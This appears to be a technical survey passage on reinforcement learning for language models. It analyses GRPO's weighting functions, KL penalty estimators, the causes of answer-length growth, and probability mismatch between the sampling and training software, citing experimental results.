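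Experiments with trained models have confirmed a shift of this kind. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a reward with a diversity bonus, under which training should settle on a mixture of two answers. For groups of four, the division moves the predicted resting point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695.

### Does the choice of function matter?

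Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any *h* to *p* itself. Every increasing *h* is highest when *p* = 1, so a model that can answer every question correctly has the same best policy under all of them. They compare this to choosing between two standard classification losses, which give the same boundary when the data can be separated perfectly. But they say *h* may affect how training proceeds, and they expect the best choice to depend on the context.

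The argument holds only if the model has enough capacity. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of question apart, and answer A is right for 60 percent of them and answer B for the rest. Maximizing the success rate means always answering A, which gets 60 percent right. Maximizing the average of log *p* means answering A 60 percent of the time, because log *p* falls without limit as the probability of answering B approaches zero. GRPO, like REINFORCE, trains the model to always answer A. Its weights are symmetric around a success rate of 0.5, so both kinds of question get the same weight and the more common kind determines which answer the model learns.

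The objective also affects training time. Suppose again that the success probability *p* is a sigmoid of one parameter, and that training follows the average update in very small steps. In units where the learning rate is 1, raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 108 units of time under REINFORCE, 20 under idealized GRPO and 5.6 when the objective is log *p*. GRPO with groups of 8 takes between 40 and 60.

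A higher learning rate would not simply make up the difference. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) proves that, in training with right-or-wrong rewards, updates in a good direction can still drive the success rate to zero if the steps are too large. The safe step size depends on the prompt's success rate and the length of the answer, so a learning rate high enough for the hardest prompts may be too high for others. The paper also shows that the success rate can stall below 100 percent when the learning rate is fixed.

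Bay and Yearick's simulation shows the effect of limited training time when capacity is unlimited. Each of its 6,000 prompts had its own parameter, so every method had the same best policy. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. If both used the same learning rate, part of this gap came from GRPO's larger steps on all prompts. Resampling groups whose answers all received the same reward was faster still, but it required 3.5 times as many samples.

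*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the choice of *h* in neural networks. Its method, MaxRL, divides the centred reward by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. For *N* answers, the weight is

$$h'(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^{N-1}}{p}$$

With groups of 8, MaxRL's weight on a prompt is 6.8 at a success rate of *p* = 0.01, 2.0 at 0.5 and 1.0 at 0.99, so it favours hard prompts without also favouring very easy ones. Drawing more samples reduces the noise in both REINFORCE and MaxRL. It also brings MaxRL's objective closer to log *p*, while REINFORCE's objective stays the same.

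The experiments compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the other answers' average reward as its baseline:

- In image classification, where the program could also maximize log *p* exactly, REINFORCE made little progress from its low initial success rate. MaxRL came close to exact training when it had enough samples.
- A transformer with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes from a supply of a million. RLOO with 128 answers per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.
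- A 360-million-parameter language model trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook them after about 30 and reached a higher peak.
- Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 harder problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's accuracy on four benchmarks. It also needed 2.3 to 19 times fewer attempts for the same chance of at least one right answer.

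These results are evidence that *h* matters in practice. They don't contradict Davis and Recht's theorem, because none of these models reached a success probability of 1 on every prompt. The maze results are particularly strong evidence because training used new mazes throughout, so overfitting cannot explain the gap.

### Rare successes and lucky guesses

Extra weight on rare successes helps only if those successes are worth learning from. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a model can guess the right answer. A lone right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group. On a question with four options, guessing would produce four right answers out of 16 on average, so a lone success is weak evidence of good reasoning.

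Open-ended mathematics has the same problem to a lesser degree. In the training set, 56 percent of the problems have answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers. Always answering "2" would score 2.7 percent, and the ten most common answers cover 20.6 percent of the problems.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same positive advantage and scales the negative advantages to balance the positive ones. If they balance within each group, Davis and Recht's formula gives a weight of about 1/(1 − *p*). This is MaxRL's weight with *p* replaced by 1 − *p*, so it emphasizes prompts that the model already gets right.

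SignBalance had a modest advantage over GRPO. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 36.6 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2 percent for GRPO and 36.3 percent for DAPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.8 percent and GRPO 42.8 percent. The smaller model's gains over GRPO came mainly from tests with a limited set of answers. Accuracy rose from 29.5 to 35.4 percent on AQuA and from 65.6 to 71.9 percent on SAT-Math. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the gain there amounts to about four answers. On MATH-500, where answers are open-ended, accuracy fell from 56.6 to 53.6 percent.

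MaxRL and SignBalance shift the weights in opposite directions, yet each beat GRPO in its own tests, possibly because the tasks differed. Mazes are hard to solve by luck, so a rare success is usually worth learning from, whereas a rare correct answer to a multiple-choice question is often a lucky guess. If so, the best *h* depends on how reliably the reward identifies good reasoning.

### Where training settles with a penalty

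Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times KL(π‖ref), the KL divergence averaged over answers from the policy. Under the best policy, the probability of each answer is its reference probability times e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

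Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO comes to rest instead. They ignored clipping and looked for policies that an update leaves unchanged. For each answer *o* that keeps a positive probability, these satisfy

$$\pi(o)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{1-x(o)},\qquad x(o)=\frac{\bar A(o)-\mathbb{E}_{o'\sim\pi}[\bar A(o')]}{\beta}$$

where *Ā*(*o*) is the answer's expected advantage in a group whose other members come from the same policy. The factor 1/(1 − *x*) takes the place of an exponential. It appears because GRPO's penalty has the gradient of KL(ref‖π), which averages over answers from the reference model. That divergence mainly penalizes the policy for abandoning answers the reference model would give, while KL(π‖ref) mainly penalizes it for giving answers the reference model finds unlikely. Papers disagree about which of the two to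 call "reverse".

When a question has two possible answers, dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO ignore the size of the gap between their rewards. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer with probability 0.1, and β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as a default in a popular code library. If the better answer's reward is only 0.01 higher, RLHF raises its probability to 0.125, while GRPO raises it to 0.96 with groups of two and to 0.999 with very large groups.

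If the gap is 1, GRPO's result is the same, and with groups of two the worse answer still has a probability of nearly 4 percent. Under RLHF, that probability falls to about one in eight billion. GRPO therefore reacts more strongly than RLHF to small differences in reward and, in small groups, less strongly to large ones.

### Estimating the penalty

Computing the exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from sampled tokens. Let *u* be a token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The three common estimators are K1 = −log *u*, K2 = ½(log *u*)² and K3 = *u* − 1 − log *u*. K1 and K3 average to KL(π‖ref) over tokens sampled from the policy, but K2 does not. GRPO normally uses K3, which is never negative and is less noisy than K1.

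An estimator of the KL penalty can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient, depending on where the code puts it. When the estimate is part of the reward, the code treats it as a constant that lowers the score. If it is added to the loss instead, the code differentiates the estimate but leaves out how the parameters affect which tokens the policy samples, which the full gradient also includes.

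For example, suppose the next token is either A or B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.5, but the policy gives it only 0.1, so the penalty should make A more likely. If a sigmoid of one parameter sets the policy's probability, the correct push on that parameter is +0.198. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with K1 and K3 in each position:

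| Estimator and position | Push on A | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.198 | Stable, best accuracy |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K2 in the loss | +0.198 | Not tested |
| K3 in the loss | +0.400 | Stable, lower accuracy |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

Putting K1 in the loss only adds noise, because its gradient is the gradient of the token's log probability, and that gradient averages to zero. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(ref‖π) at each token, in line with Vojnovic and Yun's result. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives this, and shows that K2 has the correct gradient for a single token even though its value is wrong.

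Putting K3 in the reward pushes A the wrong way. K3 grows quickly when the policy underuses a token, so the estimate is 2.39 for A and 0.14 for B. Subtracting it from the reward discourages A, the token the policy should use more. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss adds the reward's push of −0.202 to the loss's push of +0.400, which restores the correct +0.198.

At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward beat using K3 in the loss. The average relative gains were 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions for the Qwen model, and 16 and 4 percent for the Llama model. Both options also stabilized training on data from older policies, although neither has an exact gradient in that case.

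Shah and colleagues ran their main comparison with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, and this creates a new problem when K1 is moved into the reward. If every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of the penalty. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels β, so making β smaller doesn't weaken the penalty's effect on that group.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) therefore adds the penalty after computing the advantage. The usual penalty in the loss counts each token's own divergence but not its effect on later tokens, and an early token can lead the answer into text that the reference model would rarely write. To account for this, the method subtracts β times the sum of K1 over the current token and all later ones from each token's advantage. In its main test with a large model, the method raised the chance that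 at least one of 16 answers was right, and it kept the model closer to the reference than the usual penalties in the loss did.

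## Do longer answers come from the reward or from the loss?

Language models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) compared it with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The average correct answer grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206.

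Some researchers attribute longer answers to the loss, which can penalize long wrong answers too lightly. Others attribute them to the reward, which may favour length directly, or indirectly because longer reasoning solves more problems. When a learned model gives the reward, the evidence mostly suggests that the reward is the cause. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, GRPO's loss seems mainly to lengthen wrong answers, and the loss used in GSPO, a related method, shortens answers overall.

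### How dividing by length changes the update

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000. The exact policy gradient would give every token the full −1, because an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. GRPO therefore scales each answer's whole contribution by one over its length, which penalises long wrong answers less than short ones and favours short right answers over long ones.

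To see what this does to the objective, we can leave out clipping and the division by the standard deviation. Let *r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *p* be the success rate on the question. Up to a constant factor, the average update is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{L}\right]-p\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\right]$$

The first term favours short right answers. The second comes from the baseline, which normally leaves the average update unchanged. But when the code divides the baseline by *L*, the second term favours longer answers, whether right or wrong. Since *p* also changes with the parameters, the update generally fails the symmetry test and is not the gradient of any function.

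Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, each with a probability of 1/3 and its own parameter. The right answer has 500 tokens, and the two wrong ones have 100 and 1,000. The exact gradient makes both wrong answers less likely. With the division by answer length, the gradient in thousandths is +0.70 for the right answer, −0.85 for the short wrong one and +0.15 for the long wrong one. The short wrong answer loses so much probability that the long wrong one gains some.

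However, the division can lengthen answers only if the model can lengthen the wrong ones separately from the right ones, for example by continuing to write when it is stuck. If a change made every answer 10 percent longer without affecting which ones are right, the two terms would cancel when right and wrong answers are equally long. When right answers are shorter, as they usually are, the net push would be towards shorter answers.

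### Training without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by response length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, some of which predate GRPO. PPO's stated objective does not include this division. The researchers suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only changes the scale of the loss.

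Liu, Chen and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides each answer's loss by a constant such as the token limit. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On benchmark problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, though the paper plots the difference without giving figures.

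Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Length can also vary widely by chance. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO runs that differed only in the random seed for the data ended with average lengths between 652 and 2,264 tokens.

A cleaner comparison changes only the averaging rule. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in a group counts equally. An answer's length still affects this total, but only slightly. If the other 15 answers in a group have 1,000 tokens each, a token in the 16th answer gets 1.7 times as much weight when that answer has 100 tokens as when it has 10,000. Under GRPO, it gets 100 times as much.

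Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared the two rules in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. In a base model with 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO's rule left wrong answers much longer than right ones and made training unstable. A model that had already learned to write long reasoning trained stably under both rules. This difference fits the formula, since the division has little effect when the answers to a question have similar lengths. At the start of training, the standard deviation of those lengths was 110 percent of the mean in the base model and 45 percent in the other model.

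The same team also tried a method meant to shorten answers, which trains on only the shortest 8 of every 16. Answers instead grew longer than in ordinary DAPO training. Nohara and colleagues suspect this happened because long wrong answers no longer received any penalty.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to reach a target number by combining given numbers. Under GRPO, right answers grew slightly longer, while wrong ones first became shorter and then much longer. When the model trained only on right answers, lengths stayed about the same. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the division by length, but their runs varied which answers the model trained on, not the division. Their results show that penalizing wrong answers contributes to the growth, but the penalty could have this effect without the division.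 The wrong answers late in training may also have been longer because they came from harder problems.

The choice of averaging rule has little effect on accuracy. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only right or only wrong answers. Switching to Dr. GRPO changed its scores on two competition benchmarks by less than two percentage points. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO's rule with DAPO's on two models and two datasets. The best average accuracy during training differed by less than 1.5 points between the rules, and neither rule was always better.

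Huang and colleagues argue that DAPO's rule is also biased, because it gives longer wrong answers more total weight. But the exact policy gradient also sums over all the tokens in an answer, so this weighting does not depart from the expected score, though it may make training less stable. In three of the four settings, DAPO's rule ended with lower accuracy than GRPO's rule or a third rule that averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately.

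### PPO and negative rewards

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, make a separate argument about PPO. Suppose an answer of *T* tokens gets one score at the end, and let *R* be that score minus the critic's last prediction. With λ below 1, the advantage is *R* at the last token and shrinks by a factor of λ with each step back. If the critic's other errors are small, the average loss is about

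$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

At λ = 0.95 and *R* = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token answer. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when rewards are negative and shorter ones when rewards are positive.

Fatemi and colleagues tested whether longer answers come from the loss, using four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved, so every answer scored −0.5. As training proceeded, answers grew longer and the loss fell. They take this as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth.

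A lower loss for long answers does not by itself mean that training favours them. The code differentiates the loss on answers the model has already written, so their lengths are fixed. According to the formula, the loss would also fall if answers grew for an unrelated reason, so we cannot tell why answers grew from the correlation between length and loss.

The conclusion can still be right, for a different reason. Suppose a model ends its answer at each token with probability 0.001, given by a sigmoid of one parameter. Every answer scores −0.5, the critic always predicts 0, and the code does not divide by length. At λ = 1, the average push on the parameter is zero, because the penalties on the decisions to continue cancel the penalty on the decision to stop. At λ = 0.95, the penalty fades before it reaches most of the decisions to continue, and the average push is −0.49, which makes stopping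 less likely. Dividing by length also makes stopping less likely, even at λ = 1.

Both effects disappear once the critic learns to predict −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that *R* has the same sign as the score. Other errors in the critic can shorten answers, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' runs.

Every answer in the experiment scored the same, so writing more could not raise the expected score. Any systematic growth in length must have come from the optimizer.

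### Reward models that favour length

Before GRPO, models trained on human preferences also became wordier. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversation). In each case, a learned reward model scored the answers.

To separate length from quality, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated human judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

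| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. A reward based only on length also did about as well as the learned reward with the simulated judges, though the judges may favour longer answers.

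Changes to PPO could limit the growth in answer length but never stopped it. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward cut the growth from 130 tokens to 28, but it also cut the gain in reward from 0.70 to 0.40. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models were the main cause of the growth. The reward models were hard to correct. Balancing the WebGPT training data by length removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model then predicted human preferences correctly only 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

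Singhal and colleagues did not test whether the division by length made answers longer. They used TRL, one of the five PPO programs in which Liu, Chen and colleagues later found this division, so their runs probably included it, and none of their changes removed it.

More recent work keeps the same explanation for learned rewards but not for rewards that check answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models insensitive to length work well in training on human preferences. A program that checks a final answer has no preference for length to correct, and Li and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length there to inefficient reasoning, in which the model writes far more to become slightly more likely to succeed.

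Li and colleagues' version of GRPO does not divide by length, yet its answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged 12,885 tokens, with 41.0 percent accuracy. When they multiplied the reward by a factor that falls with length, the average dropped to 8,760 tokens and accuracy rose to 44.0 percent. About a third of the original length was therefore unnecessary for that accuracy. This doesn't show that the reward caused the excess, because changing the reward can shorten answers regardless of what made them long.

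### Longer reasoning that solves more problems

The simplest explanation is that models get more answers right when they reason for longer. If so, even training with the exact gradient of the expected score would make their answers longer. Nohara and colleagues tested how far this holds by training models with different length penalties. Accuracy usually rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell.

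For a 4-billion-parameter model, the best length depended on the test. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 24.7 percent with a penalty, at about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5 percent without one, at over 12,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 13.3 to 21.5 percent over the range of lengths tested.

As reasoning grew longer, the most common answer to each problem was right more often, even where accuracy fell. But individual answers varied more, and a checker that scores each answer separately gives no credit for a correct majority.

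The run without a penalty used DAPO's averaging rule, so GRPO's division by answer length cannot explain why the run's answers grew past the best length for AIME 2024. Longer reasoning may have worked better on the training problems, as it did on AIME 2025.

### When the loss shortens answers

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) replaces GRPO's token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If this ratio passes its limit in the favoured direction, the entire answer drops out of the update. GSPO also keeps the factor 1/*L* in the gradient.

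*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls the length bias in GRPO "not very significant" because right and wrong answers roughly balance each other. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the argument agrees with the cancellation in the formula above.

They argue that GSPO upsets this balance. In their runs, an answer with a negative advantage dropped out once its ratio fell by 0.2 percent, while one with a positive advantage stayed in until its ratio rose by 0.25 percent. So more wrong answers than right ones dropped out, and the preference for short right answers prevailed. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with each method under the same settings, its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

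Their variant, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the factor 1/*L*. LUSPO raised the average length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 in a 30-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose, from 11.8 to 14.7 percent in the smaller model and from 76.7 to 83.6 percent in the larger one.

When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the vision-language model's training data, the effect reversed and its answers grew longer under GSPO as well.

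### How much each cause explains

Only the GSPO experiments directly measure the effect of the division. Answers were 34 percent shorter with it than without it in the smaller model, and 39 percent shorter in the larger one.

Singhal and colleagues' results point to the reward model as the main cause of longer answers in training on human preferences. But their percentages measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, so we can't use them to work out how much of the growth in length came from the reward and how much from the loss.

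DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained using GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, provides a rough check. If GRPO's division by answer length had caused most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown much faster than right ones. Instead, both became about eight times longer, and wrong answers stayed about 1.7 times as long as right ones. R1-Zero also solved harder problems than the base model, which may have raised the average length of its right answers, but the division is still unlikely to account for most of the increase. It better explains the extra length of wrong answers in Liu, Chen and colleagues' runs, and its effect is probably largest in base models whose answers vary widely in length.

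Other parts of the optimizer can also affect answer length. Nohara and colleagues found that, with the same reward, answers became shorter with 16 updates per batch of data and longer with one. With 16 updates, the token probabilities computed by the sampling and training software also differed much more.

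## What happens when the sampling and training software disagree about probabilities?

The policy gradient theorem assumes that the data come from the same policy whose gradient we compute. In language model training, one program generates the answers and another computes the gradients, and they give the same token slightly different probabilities even when they use the same weights. This training-inference mismatch biases the update, and it can make training collapse with no change to the reward, the data or the algorithm. It also makes training improve a slightly different policy from the one users get.

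### Two programs with the same weights

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so teams use specialized inference software such as vLLM or SGLang, which generates answers to many prompts at once, one token at a time. A separate training program, such as FSDP or Megatron, processes the finished answers in parallel and computes the gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two programs' probabilities under the same weights and found that, for certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0.

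Most of the differences are much smaller and come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The format cannot represent 2.5, so each addition in the second sum is rounded down to 2.

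The sampling and training systems use different kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, and these add numbers in different orders. Many kernels also change the order when the batch size changes, to keep the hardware busy, so an answer can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

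Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model picks, which alters every later layer. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, differed between the sampling and training software. In an ordinary dense model, all the differences were small. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were small but some were extreme, and the extreme differences grew as the two programs picked different experts in more layers.

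Other causes of the disagreement are unrelated to arithmetic. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several, including inference software that reports different probabilities from those it sampled with, and text that the trainer splits into different tokens from the ones sampled. The sampler may also be using older weights than the trainer.

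### The bias in the gradient

Let *q* be the sampler's policy and *p* the trainer's. If the code ignores the difference, the average REINFORCE update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[R(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\right]$$

The answers come from *q*, but the gradient is that of *p*. To find the resulting bias, take a single token and let *s* be the gradient of its log probability under the trainer. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

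$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,s)$$

Marek and Ryabinin call the first term drift and the second signal. Only the signal depends on which tokens led to which rewards. When *p* and *q* are equal, the average of *s* is zero because probabilities sum to 1, so the drift disappears.

Suppose the next token is A or B and both lead to a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer computes A's probability as a sigmoid of one parameter and gets 0.5, while the sampler gets 0.52. The derivative of the log probability with respect to that parameter is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The average update is therefore 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = +0.02, which makes A more likely even though B earns the same reward.

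If the sampler never changed, the trainer's probability of A would rise to 0.52 and stop. Each update would be the gradient of a well-defined function, the log probability of the sampler's answers weighted by reward. In practice, the sampler receives the trainer's new weights after each step. If its arithmetic always gives A a slightly higher probability than the trainer's does, A's probability keeps rising towards 1.

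Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by slightly altering the sampler's weights while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on number puzzles. When the sampler's weights stayed fixed, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When the sampler's weights followed the trainer's, training was least stable with those rewards and most stable when the group's average reward was subtracted.

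Subtracting the average reward shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it, because the advantages average to zero over all answers to a prompt but not over the answers that continue a particular partial answer. The average advantage is positive after a promising start, so drift pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's, and negative after a mistake, so drift pushes them away.

### The policy that improves and the policy that acts

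As with data from an older policy, multiplying each answer's update by its importance ratio, here *p*/*q*, would restore the exact gradient of the expected reward under the trainer's policy. But users receive answers from the inference software, and the best weights for one program need not be the best for the other. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the deployment gap. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inference policy is the real objective. An objective stated only as "expected reward" doesn't specify which of the two policies it refers to.

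The gap may be small before reinforcement learning begins. Qi and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three number formats without training it further. It scored 29.9, 30.9 and 28.4 percent on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and no format was consistently best across their tests. Training could widen the gap if the updates relied on quirks of the trainer's arithmetic.

### A training run with no mismatch

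Training can collapse for many reasons. To isolate the effect of mismatched probabilities, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) built VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit (*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*). It shares the trainer's model code and kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size.

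The next experiment compared training with VeXact and with vLLM. Training used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither clipping nor reused data could mask the effect of the mismatch. The main model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. It was trained on mathematics problems with answers of up to 20,480 tokens and validated on problems from AIME 2024.

| Run | Training reward | Validation reward |
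|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline that began after step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The two runs had the same reward, data, starting model and update rule, so the numerical mismatch was enough to make an otherwise improving run fail. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact. In GRPO experiments, VeXact's advantage held for three random seeds and for a small Llama model, though all the tasks were mathematical.

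### Recomputing or passing on the old probabilities

PPO and GRPO divide each token's current probability by its old one. The documentation of verl, a widely used training library, distinguishes the policy that generated the answer from the old policy used to limit the update. The trainer can recompute the old probability from the old weights, or it can bypass this step and use the probability recorded by the sampler.

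Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gives it 0.55 under the same weights, and an update raises the trainer's probability to 0.60. The ratio is 1.09 with recomputation, which divides by the trainer's original probability, and 1.20 with bypass, which divides by the sampler's. PPO's usual upper clipping limit is 1.20.

Zhong and colleagues tried both methods in GRPO training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse further.

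Recomputation fails because both probabilities in its ratio come from the trainer, so the ratio doesn't correct for the sampler's different probabilities. Zhong and colleagues calculated each token's contribution to the loss twice, once with the sampler's probability as the denominator and once with the recomputed one. With vLLM as the sampler, recomputation shifted the contributions by different amounts for positive and negative advantages, so the errors did not average out.

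Under recomputation, the average KL divergence did not reveal the start of this failure because the researchers estimated it from the same ratio, which contained no probabilities from the sampler. Their K1 and K3 estimates both stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was falling. In K1, positive and negative errors also cancel. Under bypass, where the ratio's denominator comes from vLLM, both estimates rose noticeably.

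Directly comparing the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's can give a better warning. Qi and colleagues found that the gap between them grew before each collapse in their runs, and Thinking Machines saw it spike at about the time the reward crashed. An average can hide a few extreme tokens, so it is useful to check individual tokens as well. In Zhong and colleagues' GRPO run, the average gap in log probability was small in each batch, but some tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

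Bypass uses the right denominator, but the gradient still comes from the trainer. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the updates rely on numerical quirks in the trainer that do not carry over to vLLM. They trained the model on school mathematics for 10 steps and recalculated the probabilities of earlier answers after the updates. They found that 17.3 percent of token probabilities had fallen when the advantage was positive or risen when it was negative, compared with none when they used VeXact.

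Because tokens share parameters, even an exact update can move some of them the wrong way, so the contrast with VeXact is more informative than the 17.3 percent alone. The test records which way tokens move but not how far, and it covers only the start of training. It therefore supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the deployment gap caused the later decline.

### How the mismatch grows

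Li and colleagues separate the effect of old weights from the effect of different arithmetic. They calculate each token's probability a third time, with the trainer's software but the sampler's weights, and call it *p*_old:

$$\log\frac{p}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

In one experiment, small models trained on number puzzles for 40 steps. When the sampler used 8-bit arithmetic and received new weights at every step, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token. When the sampler kept its initial weights, the policy lag, which is the discrepancy caused by outdated weights, grew a hundredfold. The lag biased the next update, which could move the trainer further from the sampler and increase the lag again.

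Marek and Ryabinin describe the numerical discrepancy as a feedback loop, because each biased update also changes the sampler. But Li and colleagues use that description only for the lag, and treat the numerical discrepancy as a nearly constant push. In the example with tokens A and B, A's probability keeps climbing even though the sampler's preference for A stays the same size, so a constant discrepancy can do growing damage.

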